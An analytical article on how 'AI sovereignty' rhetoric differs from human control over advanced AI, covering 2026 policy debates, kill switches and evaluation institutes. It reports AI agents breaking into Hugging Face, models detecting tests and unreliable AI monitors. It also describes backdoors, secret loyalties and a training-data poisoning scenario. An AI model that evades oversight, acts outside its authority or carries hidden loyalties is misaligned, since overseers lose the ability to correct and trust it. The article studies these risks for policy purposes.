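# Sovereignty language and the loss of human control over advanced AI

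## What sovereignty and loss of control mean in AI policy

Sovereignty is the highest right to make decisions over a territory or a people. In the 2020s governments, companies and campaigners began to apply the word to artificial intelligence, mostly to describe a country's dependence on a few foreign firms for its chips, computing power and AI models. Over the same years, governments began to worry separately about what policy writers call loss of control, the possibility that people will lose the ability to direct, correct and stop the most capable AI systems.

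Concerns about sovereignty and loss of control share a vocabulary, and politicians often voice them together. On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the same statement, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he insisted that elected governments should shape the technology's future. These demands are separate, since an elected government could build a system that nobody can stop, while a company unaccountable to voters could keep its systems fully under its control.

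### Four senses of sovereignty

The political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished several meanings of "sovereignty" in *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999). One is independence from outside interference, which he called Westphalian sovereignty after the European peace settlement of 1648. A parliament exercises it when it abolishes the death penalty and no foreign government has a say.

Krasner used "interdependence sovereignty" to mean a state's control over what crosses its borders. A state has this kind of sovereignty when its customs service can find diseased cattle and turn them back. A state that cannot keep out smuggled drugs has lost some of it, even if every other state respects its independence. Krasner kept this control separate from recognised independence because authority, a recognised right to decide, differs from control, the ability to enforce a decision. States often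 have one without the other. For instance, a government has the authority to ban an AI model that anyone can download, but very little ability to keep it out.

Popular sovereignty is the principle that political authority belongs to the people, who may therefore decide the matters that shape their common future. For example, Ireland's parliament cannot amend the constitution alone, so voters removed the constitutional ban on abortion by referendum in 2018.

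Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or a group to govern the data, infrastructure and software it relies on. For example, a health service has it if its hospitals can still open patients' records after a foreign cloud company closes their account. The idea also applies to communities smaller than a state. *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the example of a Māori initiative that treats data as a collective cultural asset, governed by guardianship and community consent. AI sovereignty applies the same idea to chips, computing power, models and the rules for their use.

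### From "cyber sovereignty" to "sovereign AI"

China did the most to show that states can govern the internet, which many early enthusiasts had thought impossible. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a joint study by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) trace the present vocabulary of sovereignty to China's filtering system, known abroad as the Great Firewall, and to rules on service providers that drove out Google and Yahoo. The Chinese government set out the doctrine behind these measures, "cyber sovereignty", in a 2010 white paper. In this doctrine, the state is the sovereign and it controls information.

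Europe took up "digital sovereignty" with a different emphasis. The European Union wanted to write rules for the digital economy that companies would follow worldwide, as many did with its data-protection law, the GDPR. Tanner and colleagues read the European idea as covering choice and agency for society as a whole as well as the power of the state. Other countries borrowed from both models, for example by requiring companies to store data in the country where they collect it.

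AI then shifted governments' concerns from content and data flows to dependence on what engineers call the AI stack. The stack consists of the layers an AI service needs, which are minerals, energy, chips, data centres, data, models and applications. Very few countries have much of it, and most of the important firms are American or Chinese.

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips AI runs on, did much to spread the phrase "sovereign AI". At the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told officials that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence. Nvidia's publicity defined sovereign AI as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. That May, its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors to expect sovereign AI revenue in the high single-digit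 billions of dollars for the year, up from nothing the year before. Europeans had worried about dependence for years, and Nvidia linked that worry to products governments could buy. A country that follows Nvidia's advice relies less on foreign models but becomes more dependent on Nvidia for chips.

"Sovereignty" has no settled meaning in AI policy. Stanford HAI compares defining it to nailing jelly to a wall, and distinguishes a "harder" version, in which a country makes every part of its AI stack at home, from a "softer" one, in which it keeps some strategic control over its suppliers. Most countries lack the resources for the harder version, and the softer one may give false comfort because vendors keep their leverage. Companies also use the term, usually to mean that they run AI on their own premises and can change supplier. The term is ambiguous even when applied to one layer of the stack.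 A government that wants "compute sovereignty" may care where a data centre is, who owns it, or which country's firm supplied the chips, and each of these can involve a different country.

The goals that governments call AI sovereignty vary as much as the layers do. Chile and Taiwan have invested in home-grown open models for cultural autonomy, while France and Brazil have built up their regulatory capacity. Britain backed a Sovereign AI Unit with £500 million, meant to serve growth and national security.

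Tanner and colleagues define AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for increasing a country's capacity to make independent decisions about critical AI infrastructure. They conclude that almost no country can achieve sovereignty over the full stack and recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependencies, diversifies its suppliers and builds alliances. Stanford HAI reaches much the same conclusion. This seems right given the facts of the supply chain, but it also suits the large suppliers. The study discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are donors to Brookings.

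Both accounts treat safety as one concern among many. Stanford HAI lists regulatory oversight among the goals that governments pursue, and Tanner and colleagues ask how countries can reconcile sovereignty with cooperation on safety. But Stanford HAI also advises policymakers to stop asking "How do we control AI development?" and to ask how to manage their dependencies layer by layer. Control here means national control, and the advice is sensible for that purpose. A ministry that took it literally, however, could write a complete AI sovereignty plan that does not address what to do about a system that does not follow instructions.

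### What counts as loss of control

The most widely used definition of loss of control comes from a scientific assessment that Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and about thirty countries support. Its latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the definition in the same way.

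The word "anyone" limits that definition to systems that no one controls. If criminals direct an AI system to break into a bank, they control it, and the problem is misuse. If a foreign supplier switches off a model on which a country relies, the model is under the supplier's control rather than the customer's. An example is Washington's order in June 2026 that made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

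The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described loss-of-control scenarios as hypothetical, with "no clear path to regaining control". It said they would require future systems with capabilities for undermining human control well beyond those of the time. Some of these systems would also have to use those capabilities, either because somebody designed them to or because of a technical fault. Some experts considered such scenarios implausible, some considered them likely, and others thought the chance was modest but the stakes were high enough to justify attention.

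Other bodies define loss of control more broadly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) counts any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, and does not require the situation to last. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, addresses the range of definitions by grading cases as deviation, bounded loss of control or strict loss of control.

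Whether an event counts as loss of control depends on the definition. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. People stopped them, so the episode does not meet the International Report's definition, but there is a fair case that it met the UN panel's definition while it lasted. Claims that "loss of control has already happened" and claims that it is still hypothetical may therefore rest on different definitions.

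### Sudden loss and gradual handover

Many people picture loss of control as an escape, in which a system copies itself beyond its owners' reach or resists shutdown, and people lose control at a single moment. For example, an opinion article on PoliticsHome, a British political news site, describes superintelligence as something that will resist shutdown, improve itself and replicate.

People can also lose control gradually. They hand over tasks, then the checking of tasks, then the decisions about which tasks to do, and each step looks reasonable when they take it. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster, told US senators that people at AI companies are now like managers with AI employees. If the companies automate their research, those people will be more like the board of directors of a firm staffed entirely by AIs, and will rely on AI-written explanations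 to understand what is going on. Kokotajlo put the chance of that automation by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* rates gradual emergence as more likely. The two can also combine, since an organisation that can no longer check its systems is less likely to notice an escape.

There is already some small-scale evidence of over-reliance on AI. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI. It also cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Neither result amounts to loss of control, but they suggest that people stop checking when checking is tedious, and a gradual handover of control requires little more than that. Containment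 and a working off switch are remedies for an AI escaping control, while preventing a gradual handover requires limits on what people delegate and enough human skill to take the work back. Nothing will warn people when those limits or skills weaken.

### Why governments took the risk seriously in 2026

At the start of the year, a House of Lords Library briefing reported that experts agreed AI systems could not currently undermine human control. In February, the International AI Safety Report 2026 also found that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, but warned that decisions made now would affect the risk from later systems.

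The Hugging Face break-in ended that calm. Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, said in September that researchers had long expected loss of control to require three things: an AI system with a goal its makers did not intend, enough ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it to do so. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel said that it was not predicting a severe loss of control, but that it did not take the uncertainty as a sign of safety either. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, asked ministers whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

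The AI Security Institute (2026), the British government body that tests the most capable models, sent the Prime Minister a four-page letter dated 29 November. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned that unless something changes, AI may become more capable faster than people learn to supervise and control it, though they described themselves as "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham cited the letter on 30 November and read that judgement out to a parliamentary committee, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported.

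One half of the argument behind it is that AI companies increasingly use AI to build the next AI, which could end in recursive self-improvement, with systems designing better versions of themselves and no human involved. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to figures from the letter reported in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). The testing organisation METR estimates that models are improving about twice as fast as a result, according to *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026), a German blog post on the letter.

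Oversight is getting weaker at the same time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in 85% of the institute's test runs, which makes its good behaviour in them hard to interpret. Using one AI to monitor another is also unreliable. When Astra reviewed transcripts of a model's conduct, it missed 19% of the known safety violations, and it missed 51% when it could also see that model's written reasoning. At Anthropic, where some 30,000 agents work at once, an automated monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts, and people read around 50 of them. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there is no known method for making a model consistently act as its developers intend.

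These numbers measure how much work people have handed over and how little of it they can check. They are therefore better evidence of gradual handover than of a coming escape. Getting from them to the letter's main judgement requires a forecast, and the letter labels it as one. Burnham also pointed to a cyberattack, probably carried out with the help of AI, that had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline the week before. That explains some of the political urgency, but attackers' use of AI tools is misuse and provides little evidence about whether people can control the tools.

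The institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. This is a small example of limited sovereignty, since Britain's knowledge of the risk comes from firms that could stop supplying it.

### Frames, coalitions and races

In 1993, the communication scholar Robert Entman described a frame as a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some of its features and so suggests what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it and what to do about it. A sovereignty frame presents an AI problem as a question of who has rightful authority or independence, whether a state, a people or humanity.

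The institute's letter has been used to support different policies. Burnham took it as grounds for an international agreement, a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies. Two days later ai-monitor retold the same findings for German readers, but argued that a few American corporations are monopolising the technology and that European organisations should therefore run smaller models that they can inspect, locally or in "sovereign" environments. The post also recommends strict permissions and isolated systems for AI agents, which would give people in those organisations more control over the AI they use. But the danger described in the letter arises inside the laboratories that build the most capable models, and a German organisation would not reduce it by changing suppliers.

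A frame helps build a coalition for AI safety when it wins support from governments or groups that the safety argument alone would not have persuaded, and when the coalition's joint demand still binds the companies that build advanced AI after these new members join. A campaign that wins over a minister by replacing its call for inspections with a call for subsidies fails the second condition. A frame contributes to a race when it persuades a government to fund another builder of advanced AI, or persuades an existing builder to move faster or spend less on safety, for fear that a rival will get ahead. Buying a domestic data centre to run somebody else's finished model does not necessarily contribute to a race.

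The question is whether talk of sovereignty brings governments and publics into coalitions that help people keep control of AI, or mainly gives more countries a reason to race. One speech can do both, since the same minister may sign a compact and fund a national model. It may also do neither. Governments had economic and military reasons to spend on AI before anyone called it sovereign, and the word may only be a label for decisions they would have made anyway. To show that the language helped or did harm, one has to find conduct that would have been different without it.

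## Why national control of AI is not human control over AI

In September 2026, members of Britain's House of Lords called for an emergency power to shut down dangerous AI systems. Lord Clement-Jones, who proposed it, described it as a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the proposal in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. But he also argued that Britain's reliance on foreign technology companies already gives those companies and their governments a kill switch over British infrastructure. He said the best way to eliminate "existential security risks" is to end that reliance.

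Boost sells British cloud services and so has a commercial interest in this worry, but it is a common one. In a survey cited by ITPro, 74% of respondents feared losing access to their cloud services, though Proton, which ran the survey, also sells alternatives to American services. But Clement-Jones and Boost were discussing different dangers. Clement-Jones wanted people in Britain to be able to stop a system that misbehaves, whereas Boost fears that people abroad will shut off working systems. If Britain moved all its computing to Civo, foreign cloud companies could no longer cut off its access, but a runaway system would be about as hard to stop as before.

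National control is a state's power over who builds, owns, supplies, uses or withdraws an AI system that the state relies on. Human control is the ability of people, whoever they are, to direct an AI system, notice when it goes wrong, correct it and stop it. A system can be under both kinds of control, only one, or neither.

### Two questions about the same system

| | People can reliably direct and stop it | People cannot reliably direct or stop it |
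|---|---|---|
| The country controls it | A tax office's letter-sorting model, built at home, which auditors test before each update and staff can switch off the same day | A domestic company's coding agent, which keeps finding ways around the restrictions its own engineers set |
| The country does not control it | A foreign translation service that works as its maker intends, until the maker or its government withdraws it | A foreign company's agents, which take actions that nobody at the company asked for or noticed |

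Sovereignty programmes tend to overlook the case where a country controls an AI system that people cannot reliably direct. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) advises government agencies to treat the AI models they use as possible insider threats, much as they would treat an employee with a security clearance. A model with authorised access to classified networks could use that access for purposes nobody approved. Buying from a domestic supplier does not remove this risk, because the risk comes from the model's access.

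A real example of the bottom-left cell occurred in June 2026, when the American government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on an expert workshop held that month, reports that the main reaction abroad was alarm that Washington held a "kill switch", although the episode also drew attention to the dangers of such models.

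A system's row in the table depends on the country. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged in the top row for the United States, whose courts and regulators could reach OpenAI, and in the bottom row for nearly everyone else. For every country, they belonged in the right-hand column. Changing supplier moves a system up or down the table, but only a change in the system, or in how people supervise it, can move it from the right-hand column to the left.

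Both kinds of control come in degrees, which the table doesn't show. In *On the Loose*, the policy writer Dean Ball points out that the OpenAI agents never copied themselves off the company's computers, so somebody could still have cut the power. National control can also be partial. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of 72 works on AI sovereignty and related fields, notes that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them.

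We can tell whether a worry is about national or human control by asking whether the danger would remain if the system were domestic. The danger that a foreign government or company cuts off access would disappear, as would the danger that a foreign court orders the supplier to hand over citizens' data. But an agent that deletes a hospital's records to free up disk space would do the same damage if a local company had built it.

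*Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) lists six motives for seeking AI sovereignty: national security, data privacy, economic competitiveness, regulatory autonomy, cultural representation and strategic autonomy. Most of the dangers behind these motives would shrink or vanish if the systems were domestic. The main exception is backdoors, which a foreign agency can also plant in a domestic model. None of the six motives concerns a system that fails to do what its own maker wants. Similarly, the Stanford FSI memo reports that rogue agents have not been central to sovereignty debates because many governments see them as a remote risk.

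The check identifies the kind of danger but is little help in judging its size. A foreign supplier might be more careless than a domestic one, or refuse inspections that a domestic one would have to accept.

### Bostrom's "sovereign"

The word "sovereign" has an older meaning in writing on AI safety. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible advanced AI systems into several types. *Superintelligence 15*, a chapter summary from an online reading group, defines an "oracle" as a system that only answers questions, a "genie" as one that carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a "sovereign" as one that acts autonomously in the world in pursuit of goals that may be long-range. Pablo's *Sovereign AI*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, defines "sovereign" the same way.

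A minister who promises "sovereign AI" means a system that the nation controls. In Bostrom's vocabulary, the phrase means a system that acts on its own authority. That is nearly the opposite, although people might deliberately build such a system and give it goals they endorse. Bostrom did not think a sovereign was obviously more dangerous than a genie, an AI that carries out orders, because a genie's safety may depend on the single person giving them. One system can fit both meanings of "sovereign AI", such as a state-owned cyber-defence agent that runs for months on its own judgement.

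More recent work has revived Bostrom's usage. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) examines AI systems that could pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement. Today's agents mostly run on computing power that a human operator provides, and the paper treats the ability to acquire such resources independently as the key threshold. Ball expects such agents soon and considers them inevitable. They would rent computing power from many providers at once, so they would have no owner and no single point where they could be shut off. Such an agent would fall in the bottom-right cell for every country, including the one where it was built.

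### What six policies change

Governments pursue AI sovereignty through particular purchases and laws, which affect the two kinds of control differently.

| Policy | Effect on national control | Effect on human control |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic data centre | Rises, because courts and police can reach the building | Hardly changes, except that officials have a plug to pull |
| Locally owned cloud | Rises further, because no foreign owner can close accounts | Hardly changes |
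| National model | Rises, because no foreign company can withdraw the model | May rise or fall: testers get full access, but there is one more system to control |
| Evaluation institute | Rises slightly, because the state becomes a better-informed buyer | Rises, because people notice faults sooner |
| Contracts that allow switching supplier | Rises, because suppliers lose leverage | Rises slightly, because switching a system off costs less |
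| Legal power to halt training | Rises over developers within reach of the law | Rises over the same developers, if officials know when to use it |

Chatham House judges that domestic data centres offer partial gains in sovereignty even when foreign firms build them. Grohmann (2026), in *Reframing Impact Sovereignty*, is more critical of what he calls "sovereignty as a service", in which a foreign company installs a local cloud, tells the government that it is now sovereign because the data centres are on its territory, and keeps ownership of them. The money also often comes from abroad. Dale's examples include a United Arab Emirates fund that is backing a French data centre campus costing €30 billion to €50 billion, and a $13 billion data centre in north-east England proposed by the American firm Blackstone. Whichever view of sovereignty is right, moving a model to a domestic data centre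 does not make it follow its instructions.

A locally owned cloud addresses Grohmann's complaint about ownership, but as Tran points out, it may still depend on a foreign supplier's software, updates, security practices and prices. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), an engineering tutorial, calls this legal sovereignty without operational sovereignty, which is the practical ability to observe the infrastructure, decide what to do and act. The tutorial proposes letting locally run AI agents monitor and manage the infrastructure. This would increase national control by reducing dependence on foreign operators, but it might well reduce human control, because AI agents would be in charge of the machines on which other AI systems run.

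With a national model, the state or a domestic company holds the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, so nobody abroad can withdraw it. But the AI Security Institute warns that nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers intend, and this warning applies to national laboratories as much as to foreign ones.

An evaluation institute, by contrast, owns no important part of the AI stack and barely reduces its country's dependence, but it makes it more likely that someone finds a fault before it does damage. Finding faults is only one part of human control, though. If the institute cannot order a halt, it has to persuade someone with that authority to do so.

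Governments have to do a lot of work before they can use a contract that lets them switch suppliers, even though such contracts look like routine procurement. Tran lists what a public service may have to do to leave a cloud provider: rewrite its applications for another interface, move large datasets, replace its identity and monitoring services, rebuild the models it has customised, and retrain its staff. A government that has prepared for all this can leave a supplier that raises prices. It can also stop using a model that has started to behave strangely, provided the replacement does not have the same fault.

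The British proposal closest to a power to halt training is the amendment that set off the kill-switch debate. Put forward in the House of Commons by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, it would let ministers direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that data centres use or deploy, in an "AI security or operational emergency". Ministers could use this power to stop a training run in a British data centre, but only in an emergency. A halt to training does most good before an emergency, when the evidence for a halt is still disputed.

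The data centre, the cloud and the model are the expensive items on this list, and they do the least to keep AI under human control. An evaluation institute does more to keep AI under human control and costs far less.

### Possession and control

In *The Sovereignty Trap*, Eric Orlowski, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, defines AI sovereignty as a state's practical ability to shape how AI systems are built, bought, deployed, assessed and governed on its territory. A state does not need to own every component to have this ability, and owning some components may not be enough, because control over one layer of the AI stack does not guarantee control over the whole system. Orlowski warns governments against a "politics of possession", in which they value an AI system because it is theirs and care less about whether anyone can govern it or whether it is useful.

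Orlowski argues mainly that governments spend too much on prestige projects and too little on the ability to buy systems well, test them independently, probe them for failures and fit them into public services. He thinks that bargaining power in procurement, independent evaluation and compatible public systems may give a state far more control than a model with a national brand. Southeast Asian countries, few of which could afford the whole AI stack, would do better to pool their testing and agree on procurement standards. Treating sovereignty as ownership makes this harder, because shared institutions look less national.

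This seems right, and it explains how a country can spend a great deal on sovereignty and remain dependent. But the distinction between possession and control is different from the one between national and human control. Orlowski closes by asking whether Southeast Asian states can still govern effectively when others build, own and conditionally supply their AI. That question is about the power of states. A government could keep that power through well-drafted contracts and a choice of three suppliers, even if all three sold models that nobody could reliably direct. Orlowski's advice on testing does serve human control, because an examiner who looks for failures may find ones that matter for safety as well as procurement.

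### How national control can help human control

National control gives people the authority to inspect and stop a system. A regulator can demand records from a company in its own country, question the engineers and order a halt. A foreign regulator may only be able to request cooperation. Tran uses the term "authoritative corrigibility" for whether evidence of a problem can reach a body with the power to require a response and carry out a correction. A scientist may know that a system is unsafe but be unable to act because the body with that power is in another country.

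National control can also give testers better access to a model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes black-box testing, in which examiners see only what a model does, from white-box testing, in which they search its weights for malicious patterns. A customer who rents a model over the internet can usually do only black-box tests, which have become harder to interpret now that models often identify their situation as a possible test. A state can require a domestic developer to hand over the weights and the records of the training data. Testers can also get some models' weights without national control, because several developers publish them for anyone to download, though they seldom publish the full training data.

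An AI system is also harder to switch off when nothing can replace it. Suppose a hospital network uses an AI system to schedule its operations, and a manager sees signs that the system is concealing errors. If there is no alternative, stopping it means cancelling surgery, and the manager will be tempted to wait for more evidence. Tran calls the remedy "retained option value", meaning that a workable alternative survives after an institution commits itself to a technology. Stanford HAI accepts limited domestic computing capacity as a fallback for similar reasons, though with security and continuity in mind. A fallback that a government buys as insurance against a foreign cut-off also makes it easier to stop a system that misbehaves, but only if the fallback is different enough from that system. A national model adapted from the foreign one may share its faults.

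### How it can hurt

A government that has put public money and prestige into a national champion, a company it promotes as the country's leader in the field, has reasons to regulate it lightly. Srivastava and Bullock (2024) explain in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* that states seek sovereignty over AI, by regulating the companies that build it, and sovereignty through AI, by working with those same companies to gain capabilities. These aims conflict when a ministry needs a company's next model for its own plans, because it will then find it awkward to delay that model for safety reasons. Srivastava and Bullock add that governments could use the AI race to rally the public behind domestic firms, which would make a later halt harder to defend to voters.

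Secrecy is another drawback of national control. States guard their strategic assets, and they have good reason to guard model weights, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. But fewer people can examine a model that runs only on classified networks. Outside researchers cannot test it, and officials who find a fault may be unable to warn other users of the same model. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice, because the cases that would show it are also secret.

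National programmes can also create more frontier AI labs. Each new lab is another place where people could lose control of a system, and another competitor for the existing labs. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht reports that safety advocates have mostly hesitated to support European computing projects and frontier models because these might add a party to the AI race. Leicht thinks this is a bad reason, because this hesitation sets advocates against the interests of their own countries and reduces their influence there.

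The advocates' worry is sound, but it applies only to builders near the frontier, and few national models are close to it. Singapore's SEA-LION, for example, supports 11 Southeast Asian languages but is not a serious contender in the race to build frontier AI.

### Systems built elsewhere

Even if every system a country used sat in the top-left cell, a system built in another country could still harm it. An agent that escapes from a laboratory in California or Hangzhou can attack a bank in Lisbon even if the bank's own software is Portuguese and follows its operators' instructions.

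The British government used this argument when it rejected the kill switch. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off". According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the government reasoned that a shutdown in Britain would achieve little while people abroad could still run such a model or build a similar one. In *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, Hale (2026) makes the point more bluntly in the headline, which names the United States as the source of those superintelligences.

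The argument is correct about the most dangerous systems, but it does not justify the rejection. It shows that a domestic switch would not be enough, but a switch might still stop copies running in British data centres, which are the ones British officials can reach fastest.

Leicht goes further, concluding that middle powers cannot steer frontier development at all. The critical work happens in the United States and China, and Leicht sees no way that Washington would let another country dictate what it does on AI. Ball similarly argues that even a good method for aligning AI with human intentions would protect people only from the companies that used it, and nobody can impose it on every AI company.

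A government in this position can try to influence foreign AI developers or to limit the damage their systems might do. Britain soon tried the first. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a government clause from October that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives a narrower purpose for an amendment tabled on 19 October, which is to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. A foreign company will comply with such laws as long as it values the British market and its own government does not object. Leicht expects companies to enlist the American government whenever foreign rules become a real burden.

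Leicht instead recommends that middle powers limit the damage by investing in defences against misuse. That may be good advice, but stronger defences reduce the harm from the foreign system's failures without giving anyone control over the system.

### Models that secretly serve someone else

National control of AI and human control over AI overlap when a model secretly works for somebody. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model.

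Banerjee and Aarne describe three grades of such subversion. The mildest is a systematic political bias, which ordinary tests can usually detect. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular phrase. In the most serious, the model needs no trigger and looks for ways to help its principal in any situation.

One scenario, set in 2028, illustrates how an American company could build and own an AI model without controlling it. Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of engineers at the company and study how it filters its training data. They then fill public code repositories with poisoned examples that will pass the filter. The company trains its next coding agent on this material, and the agent inserts subtle security flaws, but only into software that looks American. The company finds out nine months later, by which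 time the agent has written most of the country's new code.

Parts of this scenario are already practical. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the paper on secretly loyal models, reports that Lamerton and Roger trained narrow loyalties into versions of Qwen-2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Auditors who could see only the models' behaviour failed to tell them from normal ones, and questioning the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what to look for. But Lamerton and Roger trained these models to act under specific conditions, and it is still unknown whether anyone can build a broader loyalty, in which the model chooses when and how to act.

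A foreign state has taken over some of the national control of the poisoned coding agent, though a government's list of assets would still put the agent in the top-left cell. Human control is harder to judge. With a simple backdoor, whoever knows the trigger directs the model, so the problem is misuse. A model with a broad loyalty picks its own actions, and its principal may be unable to stop it, which comes close to loss of control.

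Domestic ownership would not have prevented the attack in the story, though it makes some of the remedies easier. Investigators need records of where the training data came from, access to the weights, and monitoring tools. The tools need to come from a different supplier than the model because an attacker can corrupt the monitor too. The research agenda cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety filter. It advises governments to buy from several vendors and to obtain evaluation tools independently.

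Some of these tests could also reveal aims that nobody intended a model to have. Intelligence agencies that fear foreign sabotage and researchers who fear loss of control therefore have reason to fund much of the same work, and a sovereignty argument may win money for it that a safety argument would not.

That shared interest does not cover every case, because whoever an AI secretly serves may be domestic. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* considers leaders within AI projects a greater risk than foreign adversaries. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, the executive branch has every incentive to catch a model that favours its developer or a foreign power, but none to look for hidden objectives that favour the executive branch itself.

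### The reply that control always belongs to somebody

The best objection to separating national control from human control is that human control means control by people, "whoever they are", so a dictator with a perfectly obedient AI system satisfies the definition. Forethought describes how a small group could use AI workers to replace the people whose strikes and refusals would otherwise stop a coup. The system's obedience would not reassure anyone outside that group. On this view, anyone asking whether people control an AI system should also ask which people do.

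*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility (2026)* defines safety as preserving human sovereignty over irreversible decisions, which national control does not guarantee. It names three boundaries that people should guard: irreversible decisions, critical resources, and a system's ability to expand itself. Institutions may cross these boundaries even if no model turns malevolent, by routing more and more important decisions through whichever system handles them most efficiently. The paper therefore treats safety as a question of who may commit, mobilise and expand power.

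The objection also has a practical side. Only someone with the authority to do so can order a system stopped, and that authority usually comes from a state. A plan for human control is incomplete if it doesn't name a person, office or court to give the order.

Most of this is correct, so remedies for the two problems will often involve the same institutions. But the problems are still distinct. If nobody can direct a system, then the dictator, the elected government and the company's board all lack control of it, and settling which of them has the right to give orders will not help. Even if people can direct it, they still have to argue over who should, which is a question of legitimacy that no safety test can decide.

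National control also depends on human control more than the reverse. A foreign company can keep its system under control without help from the countries that use it, but a state can control a system only if someone can direct or stop it. In the top-right cell of the table, the government can still fine the company, withdraw its licence or cut off the electricity. If the system could evade those measures, the government would lose national control too, regardless of its laws or who legally owned the system. A government that cares only about sovereignty therefore has a reason to fund research on keeping AI under human control, including research on systems it does not own.

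## Arguments that the people should decide how far AI goes

Even if an AI system obeys every instruction, there remain the questions of who should give the instructions and whether anyone should have built it. Campaigners on the American left and right now argue that the people should decide. They apply the principle of popular sovereignty to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks.

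### The consent argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Superintelligence would change everyone's future, including the futures of people who never use it.
2. Nobody may impose a change of that size on people without their consent.
3. The public has never authorised the few companies that are trying to build superintelligence.

If all three are true, those companies may not build it unless the public agrees.

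Campaigners usually state the first and third premises and leave out the second, which is the hardest to defend. The makers of the car and the smartphone changed nearly everyone's life without holding a vote, and few people think they needed one. The premise is more plausible if it covers only changes that could be catastrophic and irreversible. But then the consent argument depends on the safety argument, because someone who expects superintelligence to be as manageable as the smartphone has no reason to accept the conclusion. For people who take the danger seriously but trust the companies to handle it, the consent argument adds that the companies would still need the public's agreement, just as an excellent surgeon needs the patient's agreement even when the operation is worth the risk.

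A company could also dispute the third premise, since in most countries people may do whatever the law does not forbid, and legislators have not forbidden this work although they could have. Senator Bernie Sanders gave the usual reply in September 2026. Democracy Now!'s *Bernie Sanders y Steve Bannon encabezan una “Asamblea Pro-Humanos”* (2026) reports his complaint that society had had almost no part in the AI revolution and that Congress had failed to act under either party. This is a fair reply to the claim that legislators consented by not acting. It is weaker where an elected government has made a choice, and CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026) notes that President Trump wants AI to accelerate.

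### The Statement, the bill and the declaration

The best-known version of the demand is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and "strong public buy-in". The word "consent" comes instead from a press release by the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the Statement. The release, *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, complains that companies are proceeding without "broad public consent".

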